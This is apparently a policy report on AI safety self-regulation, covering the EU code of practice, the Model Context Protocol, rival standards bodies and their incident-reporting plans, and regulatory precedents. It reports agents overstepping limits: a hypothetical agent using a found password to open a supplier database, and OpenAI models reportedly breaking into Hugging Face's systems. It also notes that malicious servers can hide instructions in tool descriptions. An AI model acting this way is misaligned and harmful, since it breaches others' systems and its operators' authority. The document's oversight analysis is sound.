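| Alibaba Cloud | no | not signed | no public position | no | 0.87 |
| xAI | no | signed | one chapter | yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | no | not signed | no public position | no | 0.47 |
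| Mistral | no | signed | signed | no | 0.33 |

The top three developers all signed the European code, but so did Mistral, which came last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the first half of 2026 despite refusing to sign, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Signatories also have a small advantage in the grading, because signing the code is one of the 37 things the experts considered. Another is answering the institute's survey, which xAI and Mistral did not do.

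Meta's improvement is the most informative change, since refusing the code evidently did not prevent it. In 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). In its 2026 framework, Meta identifies risks in more detail and promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, followed by test results.

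OpenAI's written policy on reporting incidents looked weaker than the code it had signed. The code's safety chapter requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. In its survey response for the index's section on incident reporting, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The code and the law may have bound OpenAI anyway, but its answer suggests that a company can sign well before it writes the internal rules needed to comply. According to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices matched the code, about a year after signing and days before enforcement began.

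Public documentation differs little between developers that signed the code and those that did not. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of AI models for use by German public authorities, scored the documentation of 39 models. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories explained the use of their models better, but disclosed less about training data and computing power. The non-signatories' models included more open-weight ones, which developers have to describe so that people can run them. The comparison may also miss some effects of the code, since much of the documentation it requires goes to regulators and business customers instead of the public.

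The evidence gives little reason to think that signing the code by itself made companies safer. It can't show whether the AI Act did, because the Act applies to every developer that offers such models in Europe, including those that didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. If the law caused this, it would have improved both signers and non-signers and left little difference between them.

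### A protocol that rivals wanted

In November 2024, Anthropic also published the Model Context Protocol, a standard that its strongest competitors adopted within months. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. The owner of the calendar writes a small program, called a server, that lists the calendar's available actions and the information each one needs. The AI model chooses an action, the application sends the request in a fixed format, and the server returns the result.

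Without a common protocol, each pairing of application and tool needs its own connector, so five applications and 1,000 tools would need 5,000 connectors. With the protocol, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software, or 1,005 in all.

OpenAI announced support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol in March 2025 and Google did so in April. Microsoft began building it into Windows that year. By December, developers had published more than 10,000 servers for the protocol. Anthropic then gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This made it harder for Anthropic to change the protocol to suit itself. OpenAI and Google had already been using the protocol for about eight months, so the transfer may have encouraged them to keep using it but cannot explain why they adopted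 it.

Companies adopted the protocol because it required little of them and was immediately useful. A company that supported it could offer its customers every server that others had already written, and each new application gave tool owners more reason to write servers. OpenAI had many more users than Anthropic and might have insisted on its own system, as Apple did with iMessage, but businesses often use models from several developers and did not want to build their connections twice. OpenAI also gave up very little, since the protocol does not affect how good its models are or when it can release them.

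The protocol's own safety provisions spread less reliably. Its specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any action before the model takes it, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. An application must follow the message format to work, but it can work without ever asking the user's permission, and some users may prefer that. A malicious server can also hide instructions to the model in a tool's description, and a larger network gives attackers more places to try this.

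Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began as one developer's idea that others could copy. Competitors copied its format of thresholds and planned safeguards, because such a document is easy to write. They had little reason to copy the duty to stop development if safeguards were inadequate, because that duty brought no customers or other commercial benefit. Each company that accepted it would also have made it more profitable for the next to continue. Anthropic itself dropped the duty after less than three years.

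Some safety measures also help products work together, and companies seem to follow these more closely. In the White House study, the eight companies whose models produced images or sound averaged 84% on labelling AI-generated content, the highest average for any promise. Many of them used Content Credentials, a shared format for recording where a picture came from, which is more useful when more cameras, editing programs and websites can read it. Apple, which was not part of the group behind the format, scored zero on labelling. Labels are also much easier for researchers to see than security measures, which accounts for part of the gap between the 84% for labelling and the 17% for protecting model weights.

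## Two rival AI standards efforts in 2026

Rival developers found it harder to agree on rules for testing and securing AI models than on a protocol for connecting them to calendars. By autumn 2026, two groups were working on such rules separately. The Open Secure AI Alliance already existed and was publishing security software. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it does not appear to have launched by early December. It grew out of a more ambitious plan for a body overseen by the US government.

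### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable AI models before release. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on FINRA, which the brokerage industry pays for and the government oversees.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would submit it for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

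Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs well-paid experts and a lot of computing power.

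Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board of his proposed AI watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and hoped it would be running by the end of the year. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials.

*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the idea's supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stronger. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's idea of a federal agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from its first day. Both men wanted outsiders to test their models but disagreed about whether the government should make the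 final decision.

### The stalled White House order

The White House had already shelved one executive order on AI in May. It would have created some oversight of powerful new models, but no licensing system. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the administration to drop the order, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Musk denied this, saying he still did not know what was in it and that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign it, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review could later become compulsory, a progression that Hassabis openly proposed two months later.

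In the summer, the administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation that would cover the companies with the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen the draft (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with President Trump in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico story cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). He had argued in an essay that month that delaying a release by even a month would endanger America's lead over China (Shopifreaks, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes the White House’s plan*, 2026).

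In early September, after the call, officials were still considering both a body like FINRA and a lighter scheme of voluntary ratings, similar to the American film industry's. But the order went no further, and accounts of the reason differ. Stan reported that it had too little support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, blamed public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they could both be true if the two executives changed officials' minds.

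Huang told a conference on 14 September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and had no scientific basis, according to The Straits Times. The president had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so he may not have needed much persuading. Musk's position is less clear. Whatever he did in May, he supported Amodei's call on 12 September for slower AI development, and there is little evidence that he opposed the summer draft.

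The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more, according to 李. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The name, the timetable and most other details come from The Information's unnamed sources.

### The Alliance and its software

In the week before the Alliance's launch on 27 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed an open letter urging policymakers to encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, instead of restricting them. Red Hat, a software company that signed the letter, describes it as Microsoft's. The Alliance supports the same cause, and its founding statement includes an appeal to regulators. The Alliance therefore combines technical work with a political position that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic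 might not want to endorse.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 organisations as partners at launch. The foundation now hosts the Alliance as a project. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes what members had contributed by early August. Amazon offered Cedar, a language for writing fixed limits on what an AI agent may do. A company could use it to let an agent read invoices but never pay them. Microsoft contributed a program that turns real incidents into tests developers can run whenever their software changes. Uber published parts of the system it uses to monitor more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

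These tools are open source, so engineers at Google or OpenAI can use them without their employers joining anything. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, depends more on who joins, because the company involved in an incident may be the only one that knows about it.

### How the findings exchange would work

The Alliance published a draft of SAFE on 4 August, eight days after its launch. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). AI developers could join, but so could cloud providers, researchers, companies that merely use AI, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Government agencies could attend as observers without control. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the draft's main rules, under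 which a member would take these steps:

1. It decides whether an event is reportable. Members must report an AI system that gets into another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They must also report some near misses.
2. It preserves the evidence, including the instructions the AI received, the actions it took, and the accounts and permissions it used.
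3. It warns affected organisations as soon as possible. Customers must hear about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.
4. It sends the exchange a confidential first report within four business days.
5. It publishes a preliminary factual account within 30 days, where legal and security concerns allow, and reports on its repairs within 90 days.

The exchange would then compare reports, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Some recommendations could be tests or rules that software can apply automatically.

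Suppose a retailer asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent finds an old password and uses it to open a supplier's private database. The retailer would have to report this even if the agent copied nothing. If three other companies reported agents using forgotten passwords, the exchange could recommend keeping passwords out of agents' reach and publish a test that plants a fake password.

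Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer would have to report an event even if nobody meant any harm or it believed its model was acting in a simulation. This closes a loophole, since developers test dangerous abilities in simulated networks and sometimes leave those networks connected to real ones.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that reports of near misses may be the most useful (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). When an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, nobody outside the company normally hears about it, although the same agent may succeed elsewhere. Existing systems for reporting software flaws are also poorly suited to these incidents, because there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

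### Why a developer might not report

The Alliance compares SAFE with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots report their own mistakes. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and pilot, once used it after straying into restricted airspace because another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he says he was willing to report himself because NASA, which receives the reports, can't punish pilots and has no commercial interest in them. NASA also kept his identity confidential, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation.

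SAFE offers less to companies that disclose damaging details. It promises confidentiality, but Axios found no formal legal protection. A developer's lawyers might reasonably worry that a report written within four days would later be used in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of the Alliance's members, many of which sell security products and would learn a great deal from other companies' reports. The most advanced developers would probably learn less from those reports while having more to disclose themselves.

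Another problem, raised by a reader of Accascina's article, is that outsiders can't see a developer's internal tests. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can see a plane on their screens, so a pilot who hides a mistake may still get caught. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would focus on shared learning rather than enforcement, so a member that kept quiet about an incident would have little to fear unless somebody else discovered it.

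Accascina's main concern is who would control the lessons. He wants individual reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public unless there is a narrow, documented reason to withhold them, and he doesn't think the company whose system failed should make that decision alone. The draft does propose independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings. Accascina would also have international public bodies help design the categories and tests, because otherwise companies close to the leading AI markets will design the system around their own concerns.

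Nobody can test these worries yet, since the Open Secure AI Alliance still lists SAFE as a draft.

### What the Authority would do

The three developers' plan covers a narrower group of models but more of the release process. According to 李, the Authority would support testing by outside organisations before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could be valuable because OpenAI and xAI have both disputed what their own safety frameworks required.

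The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. The group had discussed well-known candidates for the leading posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR. It had not yet contacted some of the candidates, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leaders the companies want than of who will be appointed.

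| | Open Secure AI Alliance | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | launched on 27 July 2026 | planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Members | over 120 organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules undecided |
| Host | the Linux Foundation | a new organisation |
| Resources | software from members | mostly industry money, if it follows Hassabis's proposal |
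| Subject | tools for securing AI agents and other software | tests, incident reports and audits for the most capable models |
| Powers | only what members agree to | undecided |
| Open-weight models | promotes them and opposes broad restrictions | would cover those above a threshold, though few are likely to be in the first round |

### Two places to report the same incident

The two bodies overlap most on incident reporting. SAFE has a detailed draft, but few frontier developers have accepted it. Three leading developers support the Authority, which has not published any rules. Suppose a bank builds an agent on an OpenAI model and runs it in Amazon's cloud, and the agent breaks into another company's system. Amazon belongs to the Alliance and might send SAFE its cloud records of the incident. OpenAI knows how it trained the model and whether other customers have had the same problem, but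 it would report to the Authority, so neither body would receive all the evidence.

SAFE could still learn something about the absent developers' models, because companies that use those models can report their own incidents. It would learn much less about failures inside the developers' laboratories, where nobody else is involved. Those failures may be the most important, because they can reveal a dangerous ability before the model goes on sale.

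Companies that reported to both bodies would have the nuisance of two sets of deadlines, on top of those in the European code. A single reporting form would remove most of the extra work, and the two bodies could agree on one without agreeing about open-weight models. The rival garment schemes in Bangladesh agreed on inspection rules because they shared factories, but most AI companies would deal with only one of the two bodies unless a customer or government required both.

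### Whether open models help defenders

The Alliance's best argument is that people can defend a system better when they can inspect their tools, change them and run them on their own computers. A hospital investigating an attack may not want to send patients' records to an outside AI company. It also needs a model that won't refuse to help because a question about malicious code looks like an attack. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight Chinese model because the safety filters on closed American models interfered with the work.

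Open-weight models give attackers the same advantages. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Muncaster that people who run a model on their own hardware can change or remove its safety controls. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions can be hard to trace, but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as capable. This argument is persuasive if open-weight models are only slightly more capable than what attackers already have, but much less persuasive for a model that would give many people an ability that only a few have now.

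The argument is also stronger for tools than for models. Anyone with the right skills can find mistakes in a security scanner by reading its code, but reading the billions of numbers that make up a large model's weights does not show what the model will do. A developer could publish its scanners and keep its most capable model closed, or give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. But the developer would then decide who counts as a defender, and might leave out a small hospital or a foreign company.

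NVIDIA has a commercial interest in more companies running their own models, because that means more customers for its chips. The Linux Foundation similarly says that open models extend competition to chips and applications. NVIDIA's interest helps explain why a chip designer leads the Alliance, but it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

The Alliance's work so far could help investigators establish what an agent did, but not who should pay for the damage. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, wanted the leading developers to take part and the industry to agree who is liable when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

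### Whether common tests would be fair

Currently, each developer chooses its own tests and decides what counts as dangerous. A common test would make results comparable, and an outside tester would address Holden Karnofsky's worry about developers judging their own models. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Hassabis told Axios that these models could carry much more serious biological and nuclear risks within 18 months, although he said the major developers' future closed models would be dangerous too.

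Smaller competitors suspect that the leaders want to make it harder to catch up. If meeting the Authority's requirements cost every developer $20 million, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Hassabis's exemption would protect a small developer only until its models became good enough to compete with the leaders. The developer would then have to hand its best unreleased model to a body that its largest rivals had set up and paid for.

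The body's design could address much of this. Fees could rise with revenue, and strict confidentiality could keep rivals from seeing each other's models. Hassabis wanted representatives of open-source developers on the board, but 李 reports that some people in the industry still fear these developers will struggle to take part in writing the standards. This concern resembles the complaint by Cohere's Aidan Gomez about who writes the guardrails, and neither a scientific test nor a generous exemption would fully address it.

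Other critics think the Authority would be too weak. Stan reported that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new institutions that may not solve the problem. The Authority's rules could also favour its founders in less obvious ways. Hassabis proposed consulting the leading developers on the first tests, which could let them prepare their models to pass. He wanted the body to write its own secret tests later.

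The current plan also lacks the most important part of his original one, a requirement that models pass the tests before entering the American market. Only a government could impose that, and the government has withdrawn. Three companies can promise to test their own models, but they can't stop a fourth from releasing an untested one. If all three agreed to the tests, the plan might still cover a large share of the most capable models. But it wouldn't cover a new developer that overtook them, and any of the three could leave when a test result would cost it money.

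### Companies with ties to both sides, or neither

Microsoft has the strongest ties to both sides and belongs to both the Frontier Model Forum and the Alliance. Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal, but the company also promoted the letter on open-weight models. Amazon also belongs to both groups and is a major investor in Anthropic. Both companies sell access to many developers' models through their clouds, so they benefit if customers think both closed and open-weight models are safe enough to buy. They would be natural intermediaries on incident reporting.

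Even Google is indirectly connected to the Alliance, because NVIDIA lists Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, among the partners. OpenAI organised its own coalition in August to bring cybersecurity defenders together.

Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is one of the Alliance's more capable developers and plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Cohere and Mistral are also members. Meta's position is less clear, because it signed the letter on open-weight models but is not on the Alliance's list of partners, and its chief executive opposed the regulator that the Authority developed from. According to 李, the working group does not expect to include Meta in its first round of evaluations but could add it later if its models become capable enough.

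The leading Chinese developers are outside both groups. The Alliance's list includes the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that surprised much of the industry, and that President Xi Jinping signalled continued support for open models. Chinese developers can use the Alliance's published tools without joining, just as American defenders can use Chinese models. But Chinese developers outside the Alliance would have less access to confidential incident reports, and members would not learn from their reports.

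Hassabis meant his tests to cover Chinese models too. If a Chinese developer sold a model as an online service in the United States, the government could in principle require the model to pass. An open-weight model is harder to control, because an American company could download it from a server in another country. Hassabis did not explain who would then have to submit it for testing. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July. The Authority could not impose any itself.

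### A fork or a division of labour

So far, the two bodies' work is mostly complementary. A developer could use the Alliance's tools to limit what its agents can do, then ask an auditor accredited by the Authority to check whether the limits work. Neither body has finished a standard that competes with one of the other's, so there is no fork yet by the definition used here. But the companies have split into two groups before writing most of the rules they might differ on.

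The two efforts are most likely to diverge first on incident reporting. If the Authority adopts different categories and doesn't share its reports, researchers will find it hard to combine the two sets of records. If it accepts SAFE's form or agrees to exchange findings, the developers can stay out of the Alliance with little harm to anyone else.

Open-weight models will be harder to divide between the two groups. Suppose the Authority decides that SpaceXAI's next Grok model is capable enough to need testing, and the company publishes the weights without waiting for the test. The Authority could call the model untested, and the Alliance could point out that any researcher can examine it. Customers would then have to decide whether a model is safer when the Authority has tested it or when anyone can examine it.

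## What happened when governments stepped in

The planned Authority could not stop SpaceXAI from publishing an untested model, but a government could. Governments can require every seller to follow a standard, or require every firm to join the body that enforces it. They can also take milder measures, such as giving firms that comply a legal advantage or requiring firms to publish safety plans. The European Union, for example, recently mandated a standard for phone chargers after a voluntary agreement had failed to change Apple's behaviour.

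### Phone chargers in Europe

In 2009, phones on sale in the EU needed about 30 types of charger. The European Commission threatened to legislate, and that June ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, agreed to make new smartphones work with micro-USB chargers. The agreement let a company keep its own port if it offered an adapter. When Apple introduced the Lightning port with the iPhone 5 in 2012, it met this condition by selling a separate adapter for €19. iPhone owners still couldn't use a micro-USB cable without the adapter.

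The number of charger types fell to three, although most manufacturers had commercial reasons to settle on a common plug anyway. In 2018 Apple, Google, Samsung and four others offered a new agreement that would again have let a phone keep its own port, as long as the other end of the cable fitted a standard charger. The Commission decided this was not enough.

The European Commission proposed a law in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in October 2022 by 602 votes to 13. The law required phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices sold in the EU to have a USB-C port from 28 December 2024, and laptops from April 2026. Apple had argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but it switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline, presumably because a separate European model would have cost more than it was worth.

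The law probably at least sped up Apple's switch to USB-C, since Apple had kept Lightning on the iPhone for 11 years and earned licence fees from accessory makers. Apple might have switched eventually without the law, because it had helped develop USB-C and had used it on laptops since 2015. The law came 13 years after the voluntary agreement, and the new iPhone followed less than a year later.

Apple's point about innovation has some merit, because a company that invents a better port can't sell it in Europe as a replacement until the Commission updates the rule. The harm is probably small for chargers, because USB-C was a mature standard that most of the industry already used, and the law only had to name it. No test for dangerous AI capabilities is as settled. A law that let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did, would repeat the adapter loophole.

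### Wireless security in China

China had less success with a mandate for wireless networks. In 2003 it issued a national standard with its own security system, WAPI, and planned to require the standard in all wireless equipment sold in the country. The rule addressed a real problem, since researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption two years earlier. But China kept WAPI's encryption method secret and gave it only to a group of Chinese companies. A foreign chipmaker would have had to work with one of those companies, and perhaps show a potential competitor how its products worked.

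Intel and Broadcom said they would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China when its WAPI mandate took effect, which was due to happen in June 2004. In March, senior US officials wrote to their Chinese counterparts to object, and in April China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. Two years later, ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard and chose a rival fix for Wi-Fi.

Chinese regulators revived WAPI in about 2009, when they began approving phones with Wi-Fi only if the phones also supported WAPI. Apple had first sold the iPhone in China without Wi-Fi, but added both Wi-Fi and WAPI in 2010. Phone makers complied in a way that any inspector could verify, but most people kept using ordinary Wi-Fi.

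The EU and China both controlled access to a large market. Apple could adopt USB-C without a competitor's help, while the chipmakers would have had to depend on a competitor to comply. The chipmakers were also in a strong position because China's computer manufacturers needed their chips and a powerful government supported them. When Massachusetts backed down over document formats, no secret standard or foreign government was involved, but the state also depended on the holdout's product. A country that required foreign AI developers to pass secret tests, or to give unreleased models to a body controlled by rivals in that country, could expect objections like Intel's.

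### How American brokers came under one body

A government can also require firms to join an organisation and let that organisation write the detailed rules. American brokers came under this system slowly. A 1934 law put the stock exchanges under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations to police their own members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one in 1939.

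Membership was voluntary, but the act gave dealers a strong reason to join. The association could forbid members to give outsiders the discounts that members gave one another. A dealer that stayed out then had to pay the public price for securities, which made it hard to earn a living by reselling them. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, described the government as keeping a shotgun "behind the door" in case self-regulation failed.

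Some firms, such as those that sold only mutual funds, could manage without the discounts. Congress brought them under regulation in 1964 by letting the SEC regulate non-members directly, but the agency then had to run a second system for a minority of firms. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required almost every broker dealing with the public to join an association. The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

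The NASD took 45 years to go from voluntary to compulsory membership. By then, it had long experience of examining firms, and the firms still outside it already had to follow similar rules, so compulsion changed relatively little. Demis Hassabis's plan for AI follows the same sequence, but he wanted the voluntary stage to be much shorter.

FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot use that much government power without supervision. A private AI body with the legal power to keep models off the market might face the same objection.

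Supervision has not prevented serious failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD, which then owned Nasdaq, had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD had to separate regulation from running the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

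Later failures had less to do with members' influence. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent, years before his $7 billion scheme collapsed. Its examiners had also visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without discovering his fraud, though he ran it through an advisory business over which they had little authority. The SEC missed it too. Compulsory membership let examiners inspect every broker but did not ensure that they would recognise fraud.

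### Whether the same design would suit AI

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy have between them advised American intelligence and standards agencies on AI. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, they set out five unresolved questions. They think a body like FINRA, reporting to the SEC, is a reasonable idea, but that its success depends on its design.

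The first problem is independence from the industry. Credit rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's main protection is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though public members can develop conflicts of interest too. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive angering any one of them. An AI body would have far fewer members. If five developers funded it equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget.

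A test of an AI model that showed how to break into a power grid would produce information that was itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination of a brokerage has ever done. A body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. If intelligence agencies took it over to protect it, the public would learn little from its work, and officials in Brussels or Tokyo would have another reason to distrust an industry-funded American body.

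FINRA can demand records from any member, whereas AI developers currently decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, under confidentiality agreements. An independent board would not solve this, because it could evaluate only what companies chose to show it. Most people who know how to test these models work in industry. Testers also have no settled science to apply. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark's scale, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

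Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend separating the work of defining "safe", building test equipment and evaluating models. They would fund the definitions only with money from outside the industry, but let developers pay for shared equipment that every evaluator could use. This would make it harder for a developer to buy a lenient standard, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to join an AI standards body. Such a body would need either a members-only benefit as valuable as the NASD's dealers' discount or a law requiring developers to join.

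### A legal advantage for firms that follow a standard

The EU often keeps technical standards voluntary but makes following them the easiest way to obey the law. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set only general requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child. The Commission asks a European standards body to work out the details, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A product that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" has a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to show why.

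A toy manufacturer that follows the harmonised standards can usually check its own product. A manufacturer that prefers another design must pay an independent body to examine the toy and certify that it is safe. Neither has to join a committee, so this approach suits holdouts that object to a consortium's politics or founders more than to its technical rules. It works only if authorities enforce the law behind the standard, because otherwise companies gain little from showing that they comply.

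The AI Act uses this system for high-risk products, but the European committee has not finished the standards. Companies that make general-purpose models can follow the Code of Practice in the meantime, but only a harmonised standard would give them the full presumption of conformity. The European Commission promised that, for companies that sign the code, it would focus enforcement on whether they follow it.

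The Commission also put some pressure on companies to sign. A guest interviewed by Tech Policy Press in 2025 said that the Commission had privately offered signatories a grace period, then admitted this after press reports. The guest thought a company that refused to sign was making itself a target for enforcement, because officials could gather information for a year and have a case ready when their powers took effect.

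Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and have a model withdrawn, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €150 billion, 3% is €4.5 billion. Models already on the market when the duties began in 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

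In its first requests for information, the office asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce serious risks, according to Mätzler. The office also opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build products on somebody else's model, and for whistleblowers. These channels may matter as much as the fines, because a developer can hide shortened testing from its competitors more easily than from its own staff.

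Enforcement still depends on a small staff and on what companies disclose. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

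The office also has to rely partly on developers' own definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a developer decides what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but doesn't have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that regulators could compare companies without telling them what to choose. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the developers. Officials would see more that way, but a team could still check the wrong things if the company had chosen what to measure.

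### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California has taken a narrower approach. It had already given legal force to the Global Privacy Control signal, which let it fine companies for ignoring a standard they had not helped write. Its AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

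This could give consortia a little influence. A developer can ignore NVIDIA's alliance, but if the alliance's rules became accepted best practice, the law would require the developer to explain publicly how it had taken them into account, though not to adopt them.

SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a large developer violates its own published framework, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about whether OpenAI had broken the law. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Since only written promises can lead to a penalty, company lawyers have a reason to keep those promises vague.

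New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version that prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models |
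|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | publish and follow a safety framework | publish and follow a safety framework | assess and reduce serious risks, and document the model |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
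| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | no | no | yes |

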